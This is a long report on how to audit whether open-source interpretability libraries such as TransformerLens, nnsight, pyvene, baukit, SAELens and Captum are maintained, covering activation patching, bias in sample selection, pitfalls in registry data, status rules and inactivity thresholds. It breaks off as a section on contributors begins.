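# Maintenance, abandonment and dependency graphs of open-source interpretability libraries

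## What interpretability libraries do, and what accumulation would look like

Interpretability libraries are packages of reusable code for reading, changing or explaining what happens inside a neural network. Researchers write most of them in Python and release them as open source, so anyone may read, install and alter the code. Examples include TransformerLens, nnsight, pyvene, baukit, SAELens and Captum. These six come from university groups, a large company and individuals, and the oldest has been public since 2019.

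A field that shares its tools this way may end up with shared code that grows from year to year, or with a collection of tools that stopped working when a student graduated. Public records of who changes the software and who uses it give some evidence about which is happening in interpretability.

### Recording an activation and replacing it

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers then revise these lists in sequence, and the model uses the last token's final list to score every token that might come next. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. It may hold a few thousand numbers, and people can learn little by looking at them.

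*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a procedure that a researcher could use to find where a model stores the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. She runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one layer's output. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces that layer's output with the saved one, and lets the rest of the model continue from there. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, the layer carried information about which landmark the sentence was about. She repeats this for each layer.

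The first sentence determines what the experiment can find. If the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" replaces the Louvre sentence, the same procedure locates where the model represents the language of the text. Different researchers call the technique activation patching, interchange intervention, or causal tracing.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets people who do not program patch activations by dragging with a mouse. In its example, moving a single activation at layer 20 from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower to one about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". But research experiments usually sweep over layers, positions and pairs of prompts. For a model with 32 layers and a prompt of five tokens, that means 160 patched runs per pair.

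All six libraries are built on PyTorch, which ordinarily returns a model's final output and discards most of the intermediate results. PyTorch also lets researchers attach a function called a hook to a part of the model. The hook runs whenever that part computes and can record or change its output.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows the same experiment written with plain hooks and with the paper's own library. The experiment sets three neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to a fixed value, and the model then finishes "The truth is the" with a word like "lie". The edit takes six lines with hooks and three with the library. Saving three lines is a weak argument for a library, but hooks become harder to manage as the experiment grows. Every point of access needs its own hook, and a hook that someone forgets to remove keeps altering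 later runs. Names also differ between models. GPT-2 keeps its layers under `model.transformer.h` and LLaMA under `model.model.layers`, so code for one fails on the other (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the general reason that engineers optimise standard machine-learning infrastructure for training models, not for taking trained ones apart.

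### Six libraries, three kinds of work

Four of the six libraries are built for experiments like the one with the Colosseum, though they attach to a model in different ways. David Bau's baukit dates from February 2022. Its README, the project's introductory page, describes it as "a kit of David's secret tools" for prototyping. It has functions for tracing and editing activations, and also includes notebook widgets and help with batch jobs.

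TransformerLens also dates from 2022. Neel Nanda wrote it, originally calling it EasyTransformer, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding very little open-source software for studying a model's internals. He modelled its core features on Garcon, Anthropic's internal research tool.

nnsight, by Bau and others at Northeastern University, appeared next, in 2023 according to Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) in *pyvene*. Its users work with any internal value of a model in ordinary Python. With one extra setting, they can send the whole experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that runs models too large for most labs. Wu and Geiger's library, pyvene, came out of Stanford in 2024. Its users describe an edit as a list of settings instead of code, and can share the edited model together with those settings.

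Captum instead computes attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Facebook released it in mid-October 2019 at the PyTorch Developer Conference (Facebook, 2021). The introductory example on the Captum page uses a toy network that takes three numbers. A method called integrated gradients compares the real input with a neutral baseline of zeros and divides the difference in output among the three numbers. In one case the scores are 0, −0.22 and −5.20, so the first number made no difference and the third lowered the output substantially. Captum can also score layers and single neurons (*Captum*, 2020). The scores assign credit for an output the model did produce, but finding out what it would have produced with a different activation requires replacing that activation.

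SAELens (2024), by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, trains sparse autoencoders and loads ones that other people have trained. Raw activations are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original from that list. The hope is that each feature stands for one thing. SAELens starts from activations recorded by another tool, and these can come from TransformerLens, nnsight or plain hooks.

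Captum, SAELens and TransformerLens could all succeed without duplicating effort. Any duplication among the six libraries is between baukit, TransformerLens, nnsight and pyvene.

### What the public records contain

A repository is a folder that holds a project's code and the earlier versions of its files. Each recorded change, called a commit, has an author and a date. All six libraries have their repositories on GitHub, a hosting site where anyone can read the history, report bugs and propose changes.

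A commit changes the repository, but most users don't see the change until the maintainers make a release, a numbered version for others to install. Python projects usually publish releases on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry. The instructions for maintainers of nnterp, the small library Dumas wrote, are to mark a point in the history with a version number, build an installable file from it, and upload the file. PyPI's verification of the files for nnsight 0.8.4, a recent release, is dated 23 November 2026.

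Users can also install a library directly from GitHub instead of PyPI. The Captum page offers both the latest PyPI release and the newest code on GitHub, with a warning that the GitHub code may contain bugs. The baukit README mentions only installation from GitHub, and PyPI has no record of those installs.

Under a convention called semantic versioning, the three parts of a version number such as 2.4.1 indicate how a release affects existing code. Maintainers raise the last part for a repair, the middle part for an addition that leaves existing code working, and the first part when users may have to rewrite their code. Version 6.0.0 of SAELens, for example, changed how the library trains and loads autoencoders, and it came with a migration guide. A leading zero, as in nnsight 0.8.4, means the interface may still change at any time. Maintainers judge for themselves which part to raise, and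 they sometimes break other people's code in a small release by accident.

Nearly every library depends on other software. Captum requires Python 3.10 or later and PyTorch 2.3 or later, so PyTorch is a dependency of Captum and lies upstream of it, while any package that requires Captum lies downstream. A dependency graph shows each project as a dot and each dependency as an arrow. For example, nnterp requires nnsight, which requires PyTorch, so their graph has three dots in a row.

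A fork is a copy of a repository under another owner. Some people fork a project to propose a correction and others to develop the code in their own direction, and the number of forks does not distinguish between them. A fork can also become a dependency. Unseal, another library for attaching hooks to language models, requires one programmer's fork of the PySvelte package for its visual displays, and users have to install that fork by hand. People also paste code from one project into another. Programmers call this a vendored copy, and the dependency graph does not show it.

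### Accumulation, fragmentation and replacement

These records make the question one that evidence could at least partly answer. Do researchers starting new interpretability work build on existing libraries, and are those libraries still maintained after their founders leave?

Accumulation means that new research reuses and extends existing tools, and that those tools outlast their founders. In the records, new packages would list older ones as dependencies, the number of dependents would rise over the years, and other people would keep making commits and releases after the founder stopped. The best reason to expect this is that sharing tools saves work. New kinds of model keep appearing, each with its own internal layout, and somebody has to adapt the tools to each one. No lab would want to repeat all that work for a single paper. In June 2026 the maintainers of TransformerLens said it could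 load more than 9,000 models, in over 50 architecture families.

Some of the expected signs of accumulation exist. An older PyPI page for TransformerLens lists Joseph Bloom as its maintainer, while the README of June 2026 lists Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson. Both pages name Nanda only as the creator. Zhengxuan Wu, the first author of the pyvene paper, has made pyvene run on top of nnsight, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues.

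Fragmentation means that groups build separate, incompatible tools for the same job, and that these tools go unmaintained when their authors leave. The dependency graph would then contain several packages with nearly the same description and no dependencies between them. Commits would cluster around a paper's publication and then stop, and bug reports would accumulate unanswered.

This is plausible because starting over takes so little work at first. A first edit takes six lines of PyTorch, and a paper about a new library counts as a publication, while a year of repairs to someone else's library usually doesn't. Wu and colleagues complained in 2024 that existing libraries often served a single project and were hard to maintain and share, and they responded by building another one. Differences in speed also give users little reason to settle on one library. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues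 timed activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B with baukit, pyvene, TransformerLens and nnsight, the slowest took about 6 per cent longer than the fastest, although on the smaller GPT2-XL, TransformerLens took nearly three times as long as the others. Because the gap on the larger model is so small, all four could keep some users for years.

Dumas built nnterp in response to the fragmentation of the field's tools, which leaves researchers to accept the limits of one library or maintain parallel code for different models. On the definitions above, nnterp counts towards accumulation because it is a thin layer over nnsight and cannot run without it, though a count of package names alone would treat it as further fragmentation.

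Both definitions assume that code should last, but perhaps it needn't. Researchers write a lot of code to get one result and expect to discard it afterwards. Once such a library has served its purpose, its idea survives in a successor that does the same job. baukit may be an example. Bau offered it for prototyping and referred readers to the code for details, and he later worked on nnsight, which can also trace and edit activations and adds the remote service. Nanda similarly adopted the interface of Garcon, a proprietary tool, and wrote his own code behind it. IRTK's developer in turn took TransformerLens as the inspiration for a toolkit in JAX, an alternative to PyTorch, and had an AI model write the first version.

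The best reason to expect replacement is that methods and models change quickly, so that a clean rewrite may serve the next project better than years of repairs to the old code. If AI models can write much of the new version, the rewrite also becomes cheaper. (That cuts both ways, because it makes needless duplicates cheaper as well.)

Replacement is hard to distinguish from fragmentation in the records. In both cases, commits to the old repository stop and the dependency graph has no link between the old library and a new one. Identifying a replacement requires a successor named in a README, migration guide or paper, and signs that the old library's users moved to it instead of scattering or writing their own.

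## Choosing which libraries to count and collecting their records

An auditor should finish her list of libraries before she checks which ones are still maintained. If she lists only the libraries she has heard of, the list will favor maintained ones, because people recommend tools that work and papers cite the tools people recommend. A library that broke in 2023 may rarely be mentioned by 2026.

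Counting only well-known libraries can overstate how many survive, an error called survivorship bias. Suppose researchers published 20 libraries for editing activations, and five still have maintainers. An auditor who looks only at the six best-known libraries may well include all five. She would then report that five in six survived, when the true share is one in four.

The six libraries introduced above carry this risk because a newcomer would still come across most of them today. baukit is the likely exception, and recent papers have begun to leave it out. Wu and colleagues cited it in March 2024. In November 2025, Dumas traced the history of the field's tools from hand-written hooks to pyvene, TransformerLens and nnsight. A month later *Interpreto* (2025), a paper about a library for explaining language models, listed TransformerLens, nnsight, nnterp and the Neuronpedia platform as tools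 for reading and changing activations. Neither passage mentions baukit. This doesn't show that people have stopped using it, but an auditor who built her sample from such passages would not have checked whether they had.

### Lists, registry searches and papers

On GitHub, enthusiasts keep "awesome lists", which are pages of links on one subject. Ecosyste.ms' October 2024 copy of *Awesome Interpretability in Large Language Models* has 14 libraries, including all of the six except baukit. The additions include tuned-lens, which shows how a model's prediction forms layer by layer, and Automatic Circuit DisCovery, which searches for the parts of a model that do a given task. A sample of famous names leaves out libraries like tuned-lens, whose latest release on PyPI was more than two years old in September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms.

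Another list, *awesome-interpretability*, also on Ecosyste.ms, does include baukit ("light, simple, and well loved"). It adds NeuroX, cupbearer and graphpatch, which its compiler calls "promising but abandoned". A list like this includes some abandoned projects, but only those the compiler noticed. The "abandoned" label is one person's opinion, so the auditor shouldn't use it to decide whether to include graphpatch in her sample.

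Lists change, too. By October 2026 Context Awesome's copy of *awesome-interpretability* had 152 resources in 18 categories, and some of them were essays that nobody could install. The auditor therefore needs a dated copy and a rule for what counts as a library. An old copy has one advantage, which is that nobody could have chosen the 14 libraries of 2024 for surviving until 2026. (They could have chosen them for surviving until 2024.)

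The rule will produce some borderline cases. One is shap, which is on the 2024 list and scores a model's inputs while treating the model as a black box. It probably falls outside the definition of an interpretability library given earlier, but Captum computes similar scores and falls inside it. The auditor can defensibly include or exclude shap if she decides before seeing any commit dates.

Searching PyPI can turn up packages that list-makers missed. But Ecosyste.ms counted about 725,000 packages there in September 2025, so the auditor has to rely on search terms, which only work if the packages' developers used the same words. The description of tuned-lens, for example, is "Tools for understanding how transformer predictions are built layer-by-layer", so a search for "interpretability" would find it only if the search covered keywords as well as descriptions. A PyPI search may also miss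 code like baukit's, which people install straight from GitHub. A researcher who releases code for a single paper often has no reason to make a package.

An auditor can find that code through links in papers. The 2024 awesome list has tables of papers with a column for repositories. Its table on the analysis of language models includes 17 workshop papers dated 15 July 2024, four of which have a code link. One of the four, on compact proofs of model performance, appears again further down with the same repository, so the auditor has to remove duplicates. Sawant and Krejčí's review is a more systematic starting point because it recorded whether each method had an open-source implementation.

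One-paper repositories need to be reported separately from libraries. One example is atp_star, which Ecosyste.ms' *mechanistic interpretability* listing describes as using nnsight to implement a method from a 2024 DeepMind paper. Researchers often expect to discard such code. If the auditor mixes 50 of these repositories with 14 libraries, nearly everything will look abandoned, and her survival rate will mostly reflect how many papers she included. It seems best to search all three ways and record how each project was found.

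### What each source holds

GitHub has the fullest records. For each repository, it shows the owner, commits, forks, stars (bookmarks that users add) and issues (bug reports and requests). A script can collect these for many projects through GitHub's API, an interface for programs. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository statistics*, the site computes statistics in the background. If they aren't ready, the first request returns only a status code, 202, which a poorly written script could store as no activity.

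Counts of people are less reliable than counts of commits. According to GitHub's *Viewing a project's contributors*, the contributor graph covers only the top 100 people and the default branch, and it omits people whose commit email isn't linked to a GitHub account. GitHub's API and website can also give different totals. According to *API Github list contributors*, a thread on GitHub's community forum, the API doesn't return enough information to reproduce the website's number, partly because one person may commit under several email addresses.

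PyPI holds the released files, their dates and the dependencies that authors declared. Maintainers can also mark a project there as deprecated, and deps.dev shows these marks too. Such a mark would be much better evidence of abandonment than a long period of inactivity. But the deprecation field was empty for tuned-lens in September 2025, so the auditor can't treat an unmarked project as maintained.

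Ecosyste.ms copies records from GitHub, PyPI and other registries and joins them, which saves the auditor a lot of matching by hand. The joined records can be inconsistent. The tuned-lens record has star counts of 512 and 422, fetched about nine months apart. Its issue total is 3, but the counts for each person who opened issues add up to 9. Its commit fields are blank, which means only that Ecosyste.ms had no count.

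deps.dev, a Google service, works out what else a user would install along with each version of a package. Mathews, in *Introducing PyPI Support for deps.dev*, describes how it follows PyPI's feeds of new releases and then calculates the result of a clean installation. This can fail for packages that exist only as source code, because finding their dependencies may mean running a stranger's setup script. deps.dev covers a GitHub project only if it can connect the project to a package it knows. It will therefore miss most one-paper code, and its counts of dependents include only public packages.

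Software Heritage and World of Code are useful when a repository has disappeared or its code has been copied elsewhere. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive started at the French research institute Inria, stores source code and commit history, and keeps them even if the owner deletes the original. World of Code, a research collection run from the University of Tennessee, links commits, authors and files across a very large number of public repositories, so it can help trace copied code. Both collect repositories at intervals and may lack the newest commits. Neither replaces GitHub's record of bug reports and replies.

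### Renamed repositories

TransformerLens was formerly called EasyTransformer. Its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* warns that the maintainers made breaking changes after the rename, and directs people with older code to a version marked v1. An auditor who searches published code only for "TransformerLens" will miss projects that still use the old name.

The repository then changed owner as well. In March 2024 Wu and colleagues cited it under Nanda's account, neelnanda-io. Four months later *Comgra* (2024), a paper on a tool for debugging neural networks, cited it under TransformerLensOrg. Both papers list nnsight under the account of its first author, Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman, but by October 2024 the repository belonged to ndif-team. SAELens moved from Bloom's account, jbloomAus, to Decode Research, and Captum moved from pytorch to meta-pytorch.

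GitHub forwards people who follow an old link, so they will hardly notice that a repository's address has changed. GitHub's *Repository redirects are here* (2013) announced this for renamed repositories, renamed accounts and transfers between owners. According to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*, the forwarding doesn't extend to project websites, and it stops if the owner later creates a new repository under the old name.

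An index that files projects by address can list one repository twice. Ecosyste.ms has one record under the old TransformerLens address and another under the new one. Both show the same creation time, to the second, on 26 August 2022, as well as 954 stars and 216 forks. A script that added them together would report 1,908 stars. The awesome lists that link to TransformerLens are also split between the records, with one under the old address and two under the new.

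Some Ecosyste.ms records list a repository's earlier names. The record for nnsight lists the Fiotto-Kaufman address. The record for tuned-lens lists no earlier name, although EleutherAI's *tuned-lens* page links to the library under the account norabelrose and Ecosyste.ms has it under AlignmentResearch. Either the record is incomplete or there are two repositories. Comparing GitHub's repository ID numbers, which stay the same through renames and transfers, would show which.

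### Old figures on new pages

A copy of the Ecosyste.ms record for nnsight, saved in June 2026, lists 388 stars and 36 forks. Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories*, a page from about the same time, lists 951 stars and 91 forks. The counts differ because the Ecosyste.ms record was out of date. The service had last updated the entry as a whole in February 2025 and had fetched the star count on 25 October 2024, so 388 was the correct star count on that October date but not in February 2025 or June 2026.

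An outdated star count does little harm by itself, but the same record gives 24 October 2024 as the date of nnsight's latest push (upload of commits). An auditor who took this as current in June 2026 would conclude that nobody had changed the library for about 20 months, although Good First Issue gives its last commit as 6 May 2026.

Old figures also make comparisons misleading. The TransformerLens figure of 954 stars, close to nnsight's 951, dates from May 2024. By April 2026, SourcePulse's *TransformerLens by TransformerLensOrg* listed 2,593.

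A small project can look dormant only because an index has stopped checking it. Ecosyste.ms listed the last push to atp_star as 10 months old, but it had also last checked the repository 10 months earlier, so the listing would not show any pushes since then.

### Counts that leave out most of the items

Ecosyste.ms' issue statistics for TransformerLens count 38 issues and 102 pull requests (proposed code changes), or 140 in total. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and a list from the same service had already reached number 855 in February 2025. Deleted items leave gaps in the numbering, and the two pages may date from different months, but neither seems enough to explain a difference of about 700, since the latest hundred numbers had taken about four months to accumulate.

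The missing items are mostly old. The repository dates from August 2022, but all 102 collected pull requests and 34 of the 38 collected issues are from the year before the count. The statistics are therefore especially misleading about who built TransformerLens. Nanda, who created it, appears with three issues and no pull requests.

A count of zero may also be wrong. Good First Issue lists "0 indexed issues" for nnsight, while Ecosyste.ms recorded 29 open issues in October 2024. The auditor can catch most such errors by comparing an index's total with the highest issue or pull request number on the project's own GitHub page.

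### What to write down

A spreadsheet with a few extra columns prevents most of these mistakes. The auditor first saves the list of projects with its date, the search terms and the inclusion rule. For each project, she then records the GitHub repository ID, the current and past addresses, and the PyPI name if there is one. Each figure gets its own row, with the source, the date the source fetched it and the date she copied it. She leaves unknown values blank and enters zero only when someone has counted and found none.

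The star counts for nnsight and tuned-lens would begin like this:

| Library | GitHub's number | Stars | Date of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnsight | 707771473 | 388 | 25 October 2024 | Ecosyste.ms |
| nnsight | 707771473 | 951 | not given; 26 May 2026 or later | Good First Issue |
| tuned-lens | 545130358 | 422 | 29 October 2024 | Ecosyste.ms |
| tuned-lens | 545130358 | 512 | 7 August 2025 | Ecosyste.ms |

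Where two figures disagree, she keeps both rows and checks the repository itself before using either.

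## Reading commit and release histories

With dated figures in her spreadsheet, the auditor can check which libraries people still maintain. She can start with the date of the last commit, but that date alone can mislead her. A small library may have no recent commits because it is finished, while a busy one may get commits every day and no longer install. She needs to check several signals in a fixed order, so that another auditor with the same records would reach the same verdict.

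### A procedure for assigning a status

Most libraries fit one of five statuses. An active library is still getting new features. A maintenance-only library gets only repairs and updates to keep up with new versions of PyTorch and of Transformers, the Hugging Face package that loads most open language models. A dormant library has had no commits for 12 months, unless this report states a different period. An abandoned library has no one to fix it when it breaks. A superseded library is no longer developed because a named successor does the same job.

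The auditor can assign a status in four steps:

1. Look for a statement from the owners in the README, on PyPI and on the repository's front page, where GitHub displays a notice if they have archived the project (made it read-only). If they have stopped work and name a successor, the library is superseded. If they have stopped and name none, it is abandoned.
2. Find the newest commit and the newest release. If either is less than 12 months old, read what changed over those 12 months. New features make the library active, and repairs alone make it maintenance only.
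3. If both are older, the library is dormant. Install it in an empty environment with the current PyTorch and Transformers, and run a small experiment, such as replacing one activation in GPT-2. If that works, the library stays dormant.
4. If the experiment fails, look for a report of the failure among the issues, or file one. If no maintainer replies within six months, the library is abandoned.

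An active library can also fail the experiment. But its developers will probably fix it, so the auditor should report a bug and leave the library's status unchanged.

A library can pass the installation test even if it doesn't support current versions of its dependencies. pip, Python's standard installer, picks versions that are compatible with each other, so it may install an old release of Transformers to suit a library that hasn't been updated. The auditor should specify the current versions in the install command and check afterwards which versions pip installed.

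A researcher also has to run an experiment, because code can load without an error and still return the wrong numbers. According to nnsight's PyPI page, GPT-2's layers return a tuple with the activations first, so users write `output[0]` to get them. If a new version of Transformers returned the activations directly, `output[0]` would select only the first prompt in the batch, without raising an error.

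The project's own tests are a weaker signal. Many projects run them automatically after each change, and GitHub displays a green tick if they all pass. But the tick covers only the tests that ran. According to the notes for nnsight 0.5.14 in NDIF's *Releases* (2026), that version added several test files, including one for remote execution. To save time, it also limited the automatic run to two files, which don't include the remote execution tests. A change could therefore break remote execution and still get a tick. Tests also usually run when somebody commits, so the tick on a dormant repository may be older than the current version of PyTorch.

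### Release counts and publishing habits

Decode Research's *Releases* (2025) lists three versions of SAELens published on 10 October 2025. Version 6.14.0 changed how the library trains one kind of autoencoder. Less than six hours later, 6.14.1 corrected the name of a setting in the example notebooks, and late that evening 6.14.2 changed the defaults of an evaluation function. A month earlier, 6.12.1 came out 35 minutes after 6.12.0, and its only change was to correct the first letter of a surname.

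Each change in these notes has a label such as "feat" or "fix", and the version number rises to match. This suggests that a program reads the labels and publishes a release after nearly every change. piwheels' *sae-lens* lists a similar run of releases in July 2025, with version 6.0.0 on the 14th, 6.1.0 on the 16th, 6.2.0 on the 17th and 6.3.0 on the 18th.

Captum's developers publish releases much less often than the SAELens developers. piwheels, which builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, lists 12 releases in *Captum*, from September 2019 to April 2026, while SAELens had ten in the 32 days up to 10 October. But Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* attributes more than 100 pull requests to Captum 0.8.0 alone, several times the number in those ten SAELens releases together. Version 0.8.0 added two methods for estimating how much each training example influenced a prediction, and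 new ways of scoring the prompts of language models.

nnsight falls somewhere in between. NDIF published ten versions from 29 September 2025 to 13 January 2026, two of them six hours apart. One of the ten, 0.5.14, combined 59 commits. Version 0.6.2 was on PyPI by 18 April 2026, and 0.8.4 by 23 November.

The auditor should therefore leave release counts out of any comparison between libraries. A fall in a single library's count can still be informative if its developers haven't changed how they publish. For most purposes, the date and notes of the latest release are more useful, but an auditor who reads only the latest notes may underestimate the work going on. Decode Research released SAELens 6.20.1 on 28 October 2025 and listed only a change to how the project publishes to PyPI. The release from the day before had added support for a new kind of autoencoder.

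The date of a library's latest release can depend on which registry an auditor checks. The *Captum* listing on conda-forge, a registry for the conda installer, has versions 0.7.0 and 0.9.0 but not 0.8.0. In early April 2026, the newest version listed there was 0.7.0, from December 2023. An auditor who relied on that listing would have seen a 28-month gap and missed 0.8.0, which was released in March 2025.

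### Pull requests, issues and health scores

Ecosyste.ms listed 637 pull requests for Captum, 420 of them from the previous 12 months, and counted none as merged. That count is probably misleading, because it would mean that Captum's developers rejected every proposed change, including their own.

Meta's way of handling open-source code probably explains why GitHub records some accepted pull requests as closed and not as merged. Engineers there often keep an internal copy of a project, import a pull request into that copy, and review it there. A program then sends the accepted change back to GitHub as a new commit and closes the original request without using GitHub's merge function.

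Two checks support this explanation. The notes for 0.8.0 link its new features to specific pull requests, and those features would be missing from the library if the developers had rejected the requests. Ecosyste.ms can also recognise merges in at least one other project, since its *GitHub / stanfordnlp / pyvene issue stats* counts 119 of pyvene's 132 pull requests as merged.

So Captum's developers do accept changes, but in a way that doesn't record a merge. An import process would leave this pattern, and so would developers combining the changes by hand on their own computers. The auditor can distinguish the two by opening a few of the requests from the 0.8.0 notes and checking whether an automated account closed them with a link to a new commit. In either case, the count of zero merges shouldn't count against Captum.

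The average time to close an issue leaves out issues that are still open. For pyvene, Ecosyste.ms gives an average of 24 days over 61 issues. RepositoryStats' *stanfordnlp / pyvene* (2025) shows that 16 of 61 issues were still open in January 2025. If the maintainers had stopped replying that month, the average would have stayed at 24 days.

Captum's issues have taken an average of four months to close over the life of the project, but only 24 days for issues from the latest year. Some of this improvement is automatic, since an issue from that year cannot have taken two years to close. A better measure is the share of issues from the past six months with a maintainer's reply, though it takes longer to collect because the auditor has to know who the maintainers are.

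Some websites combine signals like these into a single score. In November 2024, Snyk, a security company, gave Wu and colleagues' pyvene 81 out of 100 and rated its maintenance "Healthy". One reason was that a new version had come out in the previous three months; version 0.1.6 was then 18 days old. A score like this fairly summarizes the weeks after a release, but the auditor wants to know what happens in the following months.

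### The six libraries in November 2026

pyvene is the hardest of the six to place. Wu and colleagues released version 0.1.6 on 6 November 2024, with support for Google's Gemma 2 models and an updated requirement for Transformers. Version 0.1.7 followed early in 2025. The newest, 0.1.8, is one that Wu and colleagues apparently uploaded on 26 May 2025. It was still the latest on 14 November 2026, according to Stanford NLP's *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions*, the library's PyPI page.

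The PyPI page also describes pyvene as "under active development and constantly being improved". PyPI takes a project's description from the files of each release and doesn't change it afterwards, so the claim on the page in November 2026 is as old as version 0.1.8 and would stay there even if nobody published another release.

Work on pyvene continued for a while after that release. Ecosyste.ms lists a push on 1 September 2025 and 17 open items, which on GitHub includes both issues and pull requests. RepositoryStats had counted 22 in January (16 issues and 6 pull requests). Somebody was still closing them, though in some cases it may have been the person who opened them.

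Ecosyste.ms (2024) lists baukit's last push as 22 February 2024. The record also has an `updated_at` field, dated 2 January 2025. GitHub changes this field for edits outside the code, such as a new repository description, so the later date doesn't show that the code changed. An auditor who copied it by mistake would date the last push ten months too late. She should also check that the last push reached the main branch, because developers can push unfinished work to a side branch that users never see.

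baukit has no numbered releases. In November 2025 the baukit README had no notice that Bau had stopped work or that another library had replaced it. Step 1 therefore doesn't apply, even though Bau went on to work on nnsight.

Captum is still maintained, but its developers have dropped part of it. In the release notes for 0.8.0, they announced the end of Captum Insights, a web interface for viewing attributions. The PyPI page for version 0.9.0 lists Insights as retired and directs anyone who needs the old code to 0.8.0. Researchers who relied on Insights have lost their tool. In cases like this, the auditor should assign the status to the library as a whole and mention the retired part in a note.

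The table shows the results of the first two steps of the procedure as of 23 November 2026, using the 12-month threshold. The "commit record ends" column gives the latest date on which the evidence could have revealed a new commit, either directly or through a release.

| Library | Latest commit or push seen | Latest release seen | Open issues and pull requests | Commit record ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
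| nnsight | 6 May 2026 | 0.8.4, by 23 November 2026 | 29 issues in October 2024 | 23 November 2026 | Active |
| TransformerLens | | 3.0, April 2026 | | June 2026 | Active |
| Captum | | 0.9.0, 17 April 2026 | 265, before version 0.9.0 | July 2026 | Active or maintenance only |
| SAELens | 28 October 2025 | 6.20.1, 28 October 2025 | | 28 October 2025 | Active in October 2025 |
| pyvene | 1 September 2025 | 0.1.8, about 26 May 2025 | 17 in September 2025 | 1 September 2025 for pushes, 14 November 2026 for releases | Probably dormant |
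| baukit | 22 February 2024 | None | 4 in January 2025 | 3 January 2025 | Probably dormant |

Captum clearly has maintainers, but its last release with well-documented new features, 0.8.0, is more than 12 months old. Version 0.9.0 retired Insights and raised the minimum versions of Python and PyTorch, both of which would count as maintenance. Its release notes should show whether it also added features.

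The last recorded activity for SAELens is a few weeks more than 12 months old, but only because the record ends there. Its developers were publishing every few days at that point, and it is unlikely that they all quit that week. The library's status should not change until a newer record has been fetched.

pyvene and baukit are "probably" dormant because somebody may have pushed commits since the last check. For pyvene there is at least later evidence from PyPI, where no new version appeared for more than 17 months. The baukit README of November 2025 also looks the same as it did in the earlier record, though a developer can change the code without touching the README.

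The number of open items doesn't affect any of the verdicts. Captum has 265 and baukit has four, but the difference probably reflects how many people use each library more than how well it is maintained.

### Thresholds of 6, 12 and 24 months

The choice of 12 months matters a great deal for pyvene and baukit. This table shows what happens with shorter and longer thresholds.

| Library and date of verdict | Months since last known push | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
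|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit, 3 January 2025 | 10 | Dormant | Not dormant | Not dormant |
| baukit, 23 November 2026 | 33 | Dormant | Dormant | Dormant |
| pyvene, 1 September 2025 | 0 | Not dormant | Not dormant | Not dormant |
| pyvene, 23 November 2026 | 14 | Dormant | Dormant | Not dormant |

The rows for November 2026 are correct only if nobody has pushed anything since the last recorded push. The earlier rows don't depend on this, because they stop on the day Ecosyste.ms last checked each repository. For baukit, the data confirm ten months without a push, which becomes 33 if nobody has pushed since the check. For pyvene, they confirm only about two hours, because Ecosyste.ms checked the repository that soon after the last recorded push.

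If the assumption holds, baukit is dormant under all three thresholds. pyvene became dormant under the 6-month threshold in March 2026 and under the 12-month threshold in September 2026, and it would reach the 24-month threshold in September 2027. Two auditors reading the same history today could therefore disagree about pyvene just because they chose different thresholds.

A short inactivity threshold applied to releases would often have raised false alarms for Captum. Of the 11 gaps between its 12 releases, five lasted longer than six months, two of those lasted longer than 12, and none reached 24. Under a 12-month rule, Captum would have counted as dormant in December 2024, about three months before version 0.8.0 came out with a hundred or so pull requests, and again in spring 2026, three weeks before version 0.9.0.

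This is why step 2 accepts either a recent commit or a recent release. Commits are usually more frequent than releases, because developers can make many commits before a release. If only release dates are available, 24 months is the safer threshold.

For commits, though, 24 months is a long time to wait in this field. pyvene had been on PyPI for 11 months in November 2024, and Wu and colleagues published all its releases up to 0.1.8 within about a year and a half. Under a 24-month rule, an auditor would have to wait longer than that before judging the library abandoned. A 6-month rule is too short, since a student who maintains a library may spend that long on a thesis and then come back. Twelve months is a compromise, and an auditor who reports her results at all three thresholds lets readers choose their own.

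### Small libraries that may be finished

No threshold of inactivity can distinguish an abandoned library from a finished one. baukit's `Trace` function is a plausible example of finished code. It attaches a hook to a layer, stores the layer's output, and then removes the hook. As long as PyTorch's hooks work the way they did in 2024, `Trace` should need no repairs, so a commit every few weeks would be worrying.

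Other parts of baukit are more exposed to changes in outside software. `TokenizedDataset` prepares text for Hugging Face models, and a set of sliders and text boxes runs inside Jupyter and Colab notebooks. Bau doesn't control that software, so he could have finished one half of baukit in 2024 while the other half has been slowly breaking since.

pyvene is larger, and its history suggests that it needs regular attention. Stanford NLP's *Releases* lists support for Gemma and for LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text, in version 0.1.2, and Gemma 2 came with 0.1.6. A researcher with a model from 2026 won't find a release that added it. On the other hand, the README promises that edits work on any PyTorch model without new model classes, so she may be able to manage without one. The same 14 months of silence would be worse for pyvene than for `Trace`, but how much worse depends on whether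 that promise holds for her model.

The installation test in step 3 can show which parts of a library still work, and it takes an afternoon at most. For baukit, the auditor should run `Trace` and `TokenizedDataset` separately and record both results. If only `Trace` works, users who only read activations can keep using baukit, but anyone who needs the dataset code should file an issue and see whether Bau replies.

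## Measuring who does the work and who pays for it

If a new version of Transformers breaks the dataset code in baukit, users depend on Bau to find time to fix it. A library with 20 or 100 contributors may not have many more people who could make the repair, because the count includes everyone whose change reached the main branch, even someone who corrected a spelling mistake in 2021 and never came back.

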